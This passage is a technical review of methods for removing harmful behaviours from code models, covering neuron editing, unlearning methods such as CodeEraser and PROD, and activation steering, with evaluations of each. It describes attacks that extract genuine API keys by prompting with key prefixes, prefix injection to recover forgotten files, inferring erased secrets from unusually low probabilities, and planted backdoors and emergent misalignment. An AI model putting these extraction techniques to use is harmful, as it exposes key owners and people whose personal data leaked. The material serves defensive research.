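# Removing harmful behaviours from code models by editing, unlearning and activation steering

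## Harmful behaviour in code models and the parts of a model that can be changed

A code model is a language model that people train or use to write and complete program code. Most code models learn from public repositories, mainly on GitHub, which contain a lot that should not be copied, including working passwords, insecure code, calls to functions that libraries have since removed, and occasionally text planted by attackers. Models reproduce some of this material in the code they write. Retraining on cleaned data would address the cause, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every leaked password. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove a single behaviour from a trained model without changing the rest of it.

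A typical harmful behaviour of code models is reproducing secret keys from public code. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024), Nie, Xu and colleagues give the example of a Python file for a web page, found in an open repository, that contained a Google Maps key. They cut the text off after "AIza", the characters that open every Google key, and kept that line and up to seven lines before it. They then had the open model StarCoder2-15B complete 2,400 such fragments, covering several types of key. Some of the resulting keys were invented in the right format, but others were genuine, because either the service accepted them or a GitHub search found them in a public file. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) had already extracted hard-coded credentials from GitHub Copilot. Newer commercial models have the same weakness. In *Practical Secrets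 Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues obtained keys from GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and found public matches for them on GitHub.

### Four kinds of harmful behaviour

A genuine key that comes back in this way is a case of verbatim memorisation. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a string s as memorised if, for some prefix p, s is the model's most likely continuation of p, and p followed by s occurs in the training data. In the paper's example, the prefix is a copyright line that breaks off after the name Daniel, and the continuation is Daniel's email address. An invented key fails the second condition, even if it looks real. Outsiders often cannot check that condition because many developers keep their training data private. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues,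 2026) therefore claims only that Llama 2 reproduces certain passages, and leaves open whether they were in its training data.

Weak cryptography, by contrast, is a habit that can't be traced to an original. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short program that computes a message digest with SHA-1, a broken hash function, instead of SHA-256. A model can make this choice in a program that nobody has written before. When Lu and colleagues asked five open models for cryptographic code, only 46 to 64 percent of the programs, depending on the model, followed the relevant security rule. Calls to outdated library functions are habits of the same sort. A habit usually has a known correction, such as replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256, but the correction has to carry over to programs that the repairer has never seen. A leaked password has no such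 correction, and almost any other output can replace it.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) describe how an attacker usually plants one, by adding training examples that pair a trigger phrase with a chosen response, such as malicious code. The trained model still answers ordinary prompts normally, so routine testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Kim and colleagues define removal as successful if the model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent and its answers to all other prompts stay the same.

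Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to some purpose, can also cause harm outside the subject it covers. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may begin to give hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Anyone repairing the model has to correct a general shift in how it answers, because there is no particular string to delete or trigger to look for.

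### What happens inside the model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, a bracket or a few characters of a key. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

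P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it stores, to make this product of token probabilities large for the training texts. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the product, which is called the loss. The loss is calculated the same way for a password as for a loop. Nie and colleagues could see memorisation directly in the probabilities. In the 100 genuine Google keys they studied, the first few tokens had low probabilities, but by the tenth step the probabilities were above 0.9. In many invented keys, the probabilities at that step still ranged from 0 to 0.9.

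Current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and at any later depth it is simply the sum of that embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Each block of the network adds to it twice:

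new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token. Because the layers update h by addition, an experimenter can add a term to h or subtract one without rebuilding the rest of the model.

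The feed-forward layer is itself a sum. Hakimi and colleagues write it as

FF(h) = a₁(h)v₁ + a₂(h)v₂ + … + a_n(h)v_n

and each term is one neuron. The activation aᵢ is a single number that depends on the input, and the output vector vᵢ is fixed in the weights. The activation determines how strongly the neuron acts, and the output vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron with output vector (1, −2) and activation 3, for instance, adds (3, −6).

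Switching off a neuron that promotes a leaked password may also disrupt other behaviour, because one neuron commonly serves several features. This results from superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has room to keep apart. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already added their outputs to the stream. Suppose that in the example above the first coordinate favours the password and the second is useful elsewhere. Setting the activation to zero, the usual form of ablation, removes both effects, while changing the output vector to (0, −2) removes only the first. Hakimi and colleagues edit the output vector. When they tested a model on the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*,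 zeroing a neuron they had located left its recitation unchanged, but editing that neuron's output vector changed the continuation. The features of real neurons do not divide so neatly by coordinate, and an edit that spares one feature may still disturb another.

### Three kinds of intervention

Editing only specific units of a model requires finding them first. Hakimi and colleagues rank the feed-forward layers by how strongly each one's output favours the token they want to suppress, select a handful of neurons in the highest-ranked layers, and rewrite the output vectors of a few of them. In their main configuration, each request changes output vectors at most five times. The other weights stay unchanged, so the edit takes little compute and is easy to inspect. But its success depends on the search, and earlier work that Hakimi and colleagues cite found that memorised text can also depend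 on states spread across the network and on the model's general language ability. Editing a few neurons has little effect on such behaviour.

One way to change a model's weights is to train it with a loss on chosen text, which requires no search for the relevant parts of the network. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the text to be forgotten (the forget set), so each training step makes that text less probable. Used alone, gradient ascent can also damage unrelated knowledge, so most methods add a second loss term that penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions on a retain set.

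Many "selective" unlearning methods select tokens rather than neurons. Chu and colleagues call their method, CodeEraser, selective because it treats parts of a file differently. In a configuration line that contains an email address and a password, it lowers the probability of both and trains as usual on the surrounding code. The loss does not restrict which weights can change. "Selective" therefore describes the training signal accurately, but it does not show that the change inside the model is small or confined to one place.

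Activation steering alters the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. Lu and colleagues add a fixed vector at one layer, at the last prompt token and every generated token. An operator can vary the intervention's strength or switch it off, but it has to be applied on every run to have an effect.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Steering relies on directions, which are vectors in activation space that track a property such as whether code is secure. The common method, difference of means, takes the average activation over examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that do not. Kim and colleagues use it to contrast triggered with ordinary responses. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses it on 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, and cautions that the resulting vector may also capture differences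 in content or style between the two groups, a risk with the technique in general. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by using pairs of programs that do the same task and differ in one cryptographic choice.

Once a direction v of length 1 has been found, it can be used in two basic ways. For example, a residual stream with only two dimensions might have a current activation h = (3, 4) and a direction v = (1, 0).

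Adding a scaled direction means replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. When Lu and colleagues reversed their security direction, the models wrote less secure code.

Projecting a direction v out of an activation h means computing the dot product v·h, which measures how much of v the activation contains, and subtracting that amount of v to get h − (v·h)v. Here v·h = 3 and the result is (0, 4).

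Adding a multiple of v keeps the difference between two prompts, while projecting v out can remove it. If another prompt produces h = (−1, 4), adding 2v gives (1, 4), so the two prompts remain as far apart as before. Projecting v out gives (0, 4) for both prompts, so later layers receive the same vector. Projection therefore suits a backdoor, where the aim is to erase the difference between triggered and untriggered input. Addition suits a habit that one wants to shift towards a better alternative.

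Both operations can also alter useful properties whose directions overlap with the one being removed. Suppose a useful property lies along w = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) has a component of 5 along w before the projection, but only 3.2 afterwards, when the activation is (0, 4). Kim and colleagues found that the direction of a backdoor overlapped with the directions that govern whether a model refuses harmful requests. Removing the backdoor direction alone made the model more likely to comply with such requests.

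A projection can also be made permanent by editing the weights. Each layer adds to the residual stream through an output matrix W, and replacing W with W − v(vᵀW) stops that layer from adding anything along v. In the two-dimensional example, this sets the first row of W to zero. Kim and colleagues build their method on this edit and apply it to the attention and feed-forward matrices of layers 12 to 34, so the edited model needs no intervention at run time. Because their method changes weights but starts from a direction in activation space, it falls between editing a few neurons and steering.

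The run-time and permanent forms can have very different effects, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports earlier experiments on a model with emergent misalignment. Projecting one direction out of the activations at every layer cut the model's misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing the direction from the weight changes made by fine-tuning cut them only to 13 percent. A likely reason is that the original layers can still produce activations along that direction in response to the other changes from fine-tuning.

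### Four tests of a removal

Each of these methods can be judged by whether it removes the behaviour on the target prompt, whether it also does so on new prompts, whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether the removal lasts through further training.

The target prompt needs to be tested more than once, because random sampling may still produce a password that is no longer the most probable continuation. Hakimi and colleagues generate 21 outputs for each prompt, using several decoding rules, and count the removal as a failure if any output comes close to the original passage. The threshold for forgetting also has to allow for correct guesses, since code is repetitive. Chu and colleagues set the threshold for each model by measuring how well it predicts code it has never seen. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly predicts about 41 percent of the tokens in such code, so a secret does not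 count as forgotten if the model predicts more than that share of its tokens.

Testing on new prompts shows whether a method has stopped the behaviour or only blocked one way of eliciting it. Zhao and colleagues renamed variables, inserted comments and changed the formatting in the code that leads up to a key, and models still returned genuine keys. Hakimi and colleagues aim only to suppress a passage after a given prefix and do not claim to have removed the underlying information. The purpose of changing a habit is to change what the model does on new prompts, and Lu and colleagues even test their direction on types of cryptographic mistake that they left out when constructing it.

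Other ability covers both utility and specificity. Utility is general coding skill, which researchers usually measure as the share of benchmark problems solved, often on HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks. Specificity is the degree to which a change leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Benchmark scores can miss a loss of specificity, so Hakimi and colleagues check whether an edited model can still produce the suppressed word in other sentences that need it. Security scores also need a second check, because a program can avoid an insecure call and still be useless. Lu and colleagues report how often the same output is both secure and structurally valid, and in all five of their models that figure rises by less than the security score alone.

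Further training matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. If the method has only made a behaviour less likely, a little more training may bring it back, which researchers call relearning. Activation steering is simpler to reverse. It doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the added vector.

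## Erasing memorised passwords and keys

The owner of a leaked key can make the model's copy useless by revoking the key, but an email address can't be revoked. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people demand that such personal data be deleted. Chu and colleagues designed CodeEraser, their selective unlearning method, for both kinds of data.

### How common memorised secrets are

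Chu and colleagues first measured how often public code contains sensitive data. They ran detect-secrets, a tool that searches for strings in the format of a secret, over 5.3 million Python files from GitHub. After they discarded local network addresses and emails containing the word "example", 939,665 files, about 18 percent, still held something sensitive.

They then tested two small models, CodeParrot-small with 110 million parameters and CodeGen-350M-Mono with 350 million. Each model received up to 128 tokens of ordinary code and had to predict the sensitive string that followed. To save computing time, they tested only the flagged files whose sensitive data fitted within 512 tokens, which were about half of the total. CodeParrot-small scored above the threshold for memorisation on 376,740 of 473,994 files, and CodeGen on 363,806 of 501,549.

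Both counts are about 7 percent of the whole collection but more than 70 percent of the files tested. The true share of the collection could be higher, because half of the flagged files were never scored. But the threshold is lenient. CodeParrot-small passes it by predicting 46 percent of a string's tokens, and some of those can come from the ending of a common email address. The 7 percent therefore includes many strings that a model has only partly memorised. By a stricter count, Nie and colleagues obtained 1,076 genuine secrets from five code models.

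### Two measures of memorisation

Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. For a text of N tokens,

MA = (number of correct predictions) / (N − 1)

because the first token has nothing before it. The paper's example is the sentence "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team.", which has 12 tokens including the full stop. The model predicts "is", "part", "of", "by", "the" and "team" correctly and gets the other five wrong, so its accuracy is 6/11, or 0.5455. After every wrong guess the true token goes back into the text, and one error does not lead to others. This makes the measure generous to the model. A key with one wrong character opens nothing, but it could still score above 90 percent.

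Extraction likelihood lets the errors accumulate, because the model writes the rest of the text by itself from each starting point. The score is the share of n-token sequences in its output that also occur in the true continuation, averaged over the starting points. After "This", for example, the model writes "program is part of pyNLO, which is created by the". Two of the nine three-token sequences in that output ("is part of" and "created by the") occur in the true continuation, so the share is 2/9. The average over all starting points is 0.1091, far below the same sentence's memorisation accuracy of 0.5455. Chu and colleagues use sequences of 3, 5 and 10 tokens, and the longer ones are harder to match by chance.

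The threshold for forgetting is the model's average score on code it has never seen. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this code was HumanEval and MBPP, two similar benchmarks that its developers had kept out of the training data. For the other models, Chu and colleagues collected 10,000 files from repositories newer than the models, in languages the models had not trained on, such as Ruby and Rust. Forgetting succeeds when all four scores (memorisation accuracy and the three extraction likelihoods) fall below their thresholds.

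This baseline fits secrets poorly, however, because it comes from whole programs, which are full of repeated syntax. A random key is almost unpredictable. The threshold for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is 41 percent of tokens correct, but a model that was never trained on a particular key should score far lower on it. A score of 35 percent would therefore count as forgetting, even though the model probably still retained part of the key.

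### From gradient ascent to CodeEraser

With the ordinary training loss on a text x written as L_LM(x) = −log P(x), the loss for gradient ascent is

L_GA(x) = −L_LM(x) = log P(x)

Each step of gradient ascent pushes down a memorised token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with p = 0.99 hardly moves at first. The push grows as p falls, and it never fades because log p has no lower limit. The method therefore needs a separate stopping rule, and a good one is hard to find. In experiments on image models, *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) found that gradient ascent usually either broke the model or left it close to where it had started.

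A second problem is that the loss covers the whole file. If a 512-token file contains a 20-token key, gradient ascent also makes the other 492 tokens less likely, including imports, loops and function calls that the model needs for other code.

The usual retain-set penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

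Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, and q(t) is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two agree. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives both 0.5, it is about 0.37. The constraint-based method adds this measure to gradient ascent:

L_KL = −KL(forget set) + α·KL(retain set)

L_CU = L_GA(forget set) + λ·L_KL

Minimising L_CU keeps the two models close on the retain set and makes them diverge on the forget set, but it still targets the whole file for forgetting.

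CodeEraser splits each file into the secret s, which detect-secrets locates, and the surrounding code c:

L = L_GA(s) + γ·L_LM(c) + λ·L_KL(s, retain set)

Gradient ascent and the forget-set part of the KL constraint now act only on the secret. Placeholders replace the secrets, so the surrounding code keeps its structure. Chu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, λ to 0.1 and α to 1, and alternate between the forget set and the retain set so that neither dominates. Without the split, and with γ and λ set to zero, the formula reduces to plain gradient ascent.

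The second term makes surrounding code more likely, and anything the scanner misses counts as surrounding code. The scanner works from patterns, so it may overlook a password made of ordinary words. If that password is in the same file as a key the scanner finds, CodeEraser will reinforce the password while erasing the key. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner's coverage is limited but do not measure how many secrets it misses.

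### Forgetting and coding ability

For each of five models, Chu and colleagues collected 10,000 files whose secrets the model could predict almost perfectly. In each run, they picked 32 of these files at random and trained the model until the average scores fell below the thresholds. The results are averages over five runs. The table shows memorisation accuracy and then pass@1, the share of HumanEval problems that the model solves at the first attempt, both as percentages.

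| Model | Threshold for forgetting | Before | Gradient ascent | With KL constraint | CodeEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small | 45.57 | 99.74 / 3.48 | 30.71 / 2.14 | 22.14 / 2.62 | 18.69 / 3.74 |
| CodeParrot | 46.34 | 99.69 / 4.34 | 27.53 / 2.08 | 24.18 / 2.04 | 15.22 / 3.86 |
| CodeGen-350M-Mono | 48.79 | 99.25 / 13.37 | 25.53 / 11.68 | 18.65 / 10.79 | 45.13 / 13.36 |
| CodeGen-2B-Mono | 53.61 | 99.89 / 24.72 | 17.95 / 21.20 | 11.80 / 20.57 | 31.66 / 23.00 |
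| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.99 | 96.26 / 61.07 | 24.15 / 40.67 | 16.63 / 48.54 | 8.49 / 61.65 |

CodeEraser's strongest result is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Averaged over the four measures, memorisation fell by 93.89 percent, while pass@1 rose from 61.07 to 61.65. That rise amounts to about one of HumanEval's 164 problems and is probably noise. Plain gradient ascent lowered the same model's score by a third. Over one, five and ten attempts per problem, the model kept an average of 99.99 percent of its original score under CodeEraser. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 99.00 percent, but 99.99 matches the scores in its results table.

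CodeEraser did less well on the two CodeGen models, where it erased less than either of the other methods and, in the smaller model, only just passed the threshold. All five models kept more of their coding ability with CodeEraser than with the other methods. The two CodeParrot models are a weak test of this because they solved only about six or seven HumanEval problems before any erasing.

This also limits what can be learned from the follow-up experiments, which all used the larger CodeParrot model. Its HumanEval scores held steady when the forget set grew to 128 files, but declined at 256 and 512. Removing only API and SSH keys raised the scores. Chu and colleagues suggest that keys are outliers that distract the model, but it solves so few problems that the increase could easily be chance.

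The decline with larger forget sets is more credible, because it also occurs with plain gradient ascent. *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (2025) tested gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that writes code for hardware design. Pass@1 fell from 49 percent to 40, 26 and 3 percent with forget sets of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The CodeEraser experiments used forget sets far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of files that passed the memorisation threshold in the prevalence study. Erasing 32 secrets from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took about 25 minutes on four GPUs, so a single request needs only modest compute. Nobody knows how thousands of requests, processed in successive batches, would affect the model.

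### Secrets that may survive

The average score can fall below the threshold while the model still has some secrets perfectly memorised. CodeGen-350M-Mono ended at 45.13 percent, just under its threshold of 48.79. If 14 of the 32 secrets were still perfectly memorised and the model scored 2 percent on the rest, the average would be about 45 percent, and the removal would count as a success. The worst case matters more than the average for passwords, but Chu and colleagues do not report scores for individual secrets, so readers cannot tell how many remained.

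The scores also depend on greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so they miss secrets that appear only under random sampling. A secret with a 1 percent chance of appearing in one completion has about a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128 completions (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). *Leak@k* (2025) measured this effect on ordinary text, and leakage rose sharply with the number of samples for all the unlearning methods it covered. Attackers can sample a model repeatedly without access to its weights, as Zhao and colleagues did with commercial models.

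CodeEraser produced much weaker forgetting when Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *UNBIND*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B on 300 Python examples from each of two code collections, then tried to remove those examples. After CodeEraser, the number of HumanEval+ problems the models solved changed by at most five out of 164. But the overlap between the models' completions and the original code fell by only 2 to 20 percent. In the setting where it fell by 20 percent, the overlap for a control model that had never seen the examples was 81 percent lower than for the model that had.

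Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. Shan and colleagues treated code continuations of up to 384 tokens as the secret, and they stopped after ten training updates whether or not the model had forgotten. Their result is weak evidence about short keys, but it does show that the published learning rate and loss weights are not enough to ensure forgetting. Someone has to check the scores and continue training if necessary. Chu and colleagues also report no test of relearning, so it is unknown whether the erased secrets would return after further fine-tuning.

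### Whether the removal leaves a trace

After CodeEraser, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly predicts 8.49 percent of the tokens in the erased secrets, compared with 40.99 percent in code it has never seen. Chu and colleagues discuss such overshooting as a risk to coding ability, but it could also be a privacy risk. Unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if the secret had never been in the training data. Such a model would not avoid one particular string, so the avoidance could reveal that the string had been erased.

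Suppose the next character of a key is one of 64 possibilities. A model that has never seen the key would give each a probability of roughly 1 in 64, while gradient ascent might push the correct one down to 1 in a million. Someone with a list of candidate keys and access to the model's probabilities could then identify the real key as the one to which the model gives an unusually low probability.

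Experiments on ordinary text have demonstrated this risk. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, found that many methods reduced recall of the deleted text below the level of a model retrained without it. A statistical test could then reveal that the text had been in the training data. Plain gradient ascent consistently reduced recall too far.

Unlearning does not always leave a trace, though. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested whether an outsider could tell deleted records from other text by the model's answers, with a retrained model as the control. Of eleven methods, four passed, three passed in part and four failed. Plain gradient ascent passed in part, but gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set failed. The combined method was the most similar to CodeEraser of those tested.

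Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that classifiers could tell unlearned models from the originals with over 90 percent accuracy, even from answers to unrelated questions. An attacker could use such a classifier to choose which models to probe, but not to learn which secrets they once held. The experiments used ordinary text and two other unlearning methods.

It is still unclear whether CodeEraser leaves a trace, because the 40.99 percent comes from whole programs. A model might well predict only 8 percent of the tokens in a random key it had never seen, in which case the erased keys would not stand out. Scoring the model on new keys in the same format could settle the question, as could training a second model without the secrets. The control model of Shan and colleagues shows that the second option is feasible on a small scale, but Chu and colleagues report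 neither control.

### An earlier study with invented people

Gu, Qu and colleagues reported much better results for the simpler methods in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (February 2025). They tested gradient ascent, alone and with two kinds of retain-set term, on eight code models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters. They generated 500 fictional résumés as the forget set. GPT-4 turned ten private questions about each person into unfinished Python functions, for example one that listed a name and an occupation and left the address blank. The models trained on 90 percent of these functions and completed the rest, and five reviewers checked the completions for personal information.

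Before unlearning, 28.6 percent of CodeLlama-7B's completions leaked personal information. Plain gradient ascent cut this to 6.8 percent, and adding ordinary training on the retain set cut it to 5.6 percent. Pass@1 fell from 69.3 percent to 67.2 percent with gradient ascent alone and to 68.8 percent with the added training, a far smaller loss than gradient ascent caused in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One likely reason is that Gu and colleagues stopped training when performance on the retain set got worse. They also took their test problems from the same datasets as the retain set, which favours the methods that train on it.

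However, this experiment probably did not measure memorisation. The people were invented, and the procedure does not include training the models on the résumés before unlearning begins. In one published example of a leak, the model completes Oliver Lee's address as 1234 Maple Lane, New York City. Another example has the same address for Emily Brown, so it looks more like a stock answer than a memorised one.

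After unlearning, the models most often avoided a leak by writing a variable name or abbreviation in place of the private detail. In other cases, they returned the variable without a value or left the field blank. Gradient ascent seems to have trained them to withhold personal details in general, even in functions outside the training set. This is useful, but it is not the same as erasing a particular password.

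Gu and colleagues also warn that unlearning shifts leaks from the detail requested to other details about the same person. In CodeLlama-7B, with ordinary training on the retain set, these indirect leaks fell from about 12.6 to 3.6 percent of completions. Direct leaks fell faster, so the indirect share of all leaks rose from 44 to 65 percent.

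## Forgetting copied files and known vulnerable snippets

CodeEraser can spare most of a file because a leaked key takes up only a small part of it. The owner of a copyrighted file, however, wants the whole text gone, including loops and function calls that also appear in thousands of other programs. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that four standard unlearning methods reached a forgetting score of about 90 percent on such files, but CodeLlama-7B lost more than 60 percent of its coding ability. At the point of strongest forgetting, it solved almost no HumanEval problems. Jiang and colleagues then designed their own method, PROD (Probabilistic Redistribution for Output Distribution), and tested it on copied files and on snippets with known security flaws.

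### How standard unlearning damages a code model

Some of the damaged models returned nothing, some repeated a common token such as a line break, and others wrote code that broke the rules of the language. Jiang and colleagues asked for a short function to compute the mean absolute deviation of a list. After gradient ascent, the model gave no answer. Another model wrote "return" followed by a column of numbered, empty comments. A third began a plausible loop but subtracted the first number in the list instead of the mean, then broke off with a leftover training marker.

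Code is sensitive to such damage because small errors add up. A reader can understand a sentence with one odd word, but a program with a missing bracket does not run. If a function has 100 tokens that must all be right, and the chance of an error at each token is 0.1 percent, about 90 percent of such functions will be correct. At 1 percent, only about 37 percent will be.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the damage to the standard methods lowering the probability of every token in a snippet, including syntax that other programs need. Their training set-up probably made the damage worse, because none of the four methods had a retain set and they chose every learning rate only for its effect on forgetting.

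Results from Shan and colleagues suggest that the collapse is avoidable. They tested SimNPO, a variant of one of the four methods, with a KL penalty on a retain set. They used it to make Qwen2.5-Coder-7B forget functions from CodeSearchNet, a public code collection. Overlap with the forgotten code fell from 0.485 to 0.098, compared with 0.091 for a control model that never trained on those functions. The model solved 79 problems on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, compared with 78 before. CodeLlama-7B fared worse under the same method, falling from 125 problems solved to 77 on MBPP+, the stricter version of MBPP.

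### DPO, NPO and FLAT

Besides gradient ascent, Jiang and colleagues tested three losses, known as DPO, NPO and FLAT. Write y_f for the text to forget and y_e for a stock reply such as "I don't know". For any text y that follows a prompt x, let

r(y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a general method for training a model to prefer one answer to another. For unlearning, the preferred answer is the stock reply:

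L_DPO = −log σ(β log r(y_e) − β log r(y_f))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss reacts to a change in r. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the preferred answer:

L_NPO = −log σ(−β log r(y_f)) = log(1 + r(y_f)^β)

Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, the NPO loss approaches zero as the forgotten text becomes improbable, and the push on the model fades. FLAT (Forget data only Loss AdjusTment) works with a(y), the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of y. In its KL form, as Shan and colleagues write it, the loss is

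L_FLAT = exp(a(y_f) − 1) − a(y_e)

DPO and FLAT reward a refusal, which may explain some of the empty answers. Gradient ascent and NPO have no target output. When they lower a token's probability, other tokens must gain it, but the loss is the same whether those tokens are line breaks, training markers or valid code.

### How PROD chooses a replacement

PROD specifies where the lost probability should go. It gives the model the true text of the file up to some point and records the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the file continues with `result` after the word `return`, and the model considers five candidates:

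| Next token | Original | Target removed | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| `result` (in the file) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| `output` | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| `data` | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| `values` | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0 |
| `None` | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0 |

PROD sets the target token's probability to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.40. This also raises the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so PROD keeps only the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8. In this example, those are `output` and `data`. Dividing their probabilities by 0.8 gives the final distribution, p_T.

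The model then trains towards p_T at every position t in the file, using the cross-entropy loss

L_PROD = −Σ_t Σ_w p_T(w) log π(w)

where w runs over the vocabulary. This loss has a floor, which it reaches when the model's probabilities match p_T. In the example it starts at about 1.80 and cannot go below 0.66. Training therefore has a natural end point.

The order of the two edits matters. If the cut came first, `result` and `output` would already add up to 0.8, and removing `result` would leave `output` with a probability of 1. PROD also computes the target distribution only once, from the original model, because a target that changed during training tended to make the model repeat its most frequent token.

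Jiang and colleagues also tried giving the forgotten token a negative target, −α times its original probability. This adds a form of gradient ascent to the loss, which no longer has a lower bound. In their 2025 experiments, positive values of α led to collapse, and α = 0 worked best. A cutoff of 0.8 also did better than no cutoff.

When the goal is to forget a whole file, PROD targets every token in turn, including brackets and colons. If a closing bracket has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up has 0.006, removing the bracket raises the runner-up to 0.6, even if it makes the line invalid. PROD works well where the original model's second most likely token is reasonable, as it often is for names, but syntax sometimes permits only one token. This could be one reason why PROD still reduces coding ability somewhat.

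### The benchmark and the dominance ratio

Jiang and colleagues took 100 copied files from The Stack, a large collection of public code, leaving out tests, simple examples and templates. They trained each model to forget the entire file, then prompted it with the first half and compared its continuation with the actual second half. The forgetting score is 1 − BLEU, where BLEU measures the overlap in short sequences of tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, so a higher score means more forgetting. They chose a measure of wording because copyright protects expression, not ideas.

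The vulnerable code consists of 1,916 snippets from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark. They cover eight programming languages and 50 types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaws. The model continues the code that leads up to a known flaw. A third task in the benchmark deals with outdated library calls. HumanEval measures coding ability for all three tasks.

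To combine forgetting with coding ability, Jiang and colleagues introduced the Pareto dominance ratio. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The ratio is the share of rival methods that a method dominates:

PDR = (number of rivals dominated) / (number of rivals)

| Method | Copied files | Vulnerable snippets |
|---|---|---|
| PROD | 0.418 | 0.704 |
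| Gradient ascent | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| NPO | 0.006 | 0.245 |
| DPO | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| FLAT | 0.000 | 0.061 |

PROD leads clearly on both tasks, but the ratio is hard to interpret. Each method is compared with four others, so one round of comparisons can only give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The published figures presumably combine many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The ratio also ignores the size of a lead. Often neither method dominates, so a result of 0.418 does not mean that the other methods did better than PROD in the remaining comparisons. For example, a model with a forgetting score of 0.90 that solves 30 percent of the problems does not dominate one that scores 0.95 and solves 2 percent, although only the first is useful to a programmer.

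Jiang and colleagues report PROD's underlying scores only as curves. They describe four models of about 7 billion parameters forgetting the copied files almost perfectly, while coding ability fell and then levelled off. CodeLlama and StarCoder lost the least coding ability. In a blind comparison of 20 outputs per task, three developers preferred PROD's outputs to those of the other methods in 76 to 92 percent of cases, mainly because the others were often empty or garbled.

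### Prompts that contain part of the file

Forgotten code may return if the prompt includes more of it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with prefix injection, in which an attacker adds a growing number of tokens from the copied file to the prompt. The overlap between the model's continuations and the original stayed at about 0.05 with PROD but was above 0.3 with each of the other methods.

The comparison included only checkpoints that kept at least 60 percent of their original HumanEval score. This sensibly excludes models that resist the attack because they can no longer write code, but it makes the comparison uneven. The other methods reached strong forgetting only after losing more ability than the rule allowed, so their eligible checkpoints probably came from early in training, when the models still retained much of the file. The result is good evidence that no other method combined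 strong forgetting with usable code, but weaker evidence that what those methods did forget was easier to recover.

The attack is also a mild test of PROD. PROD already trains on predictions that follow the file's true text, so a prompt with more of that text recreates the training conditions. Renaming variables or sampling repeatedly at random would be a harder test.

### Planted memories and a separate test

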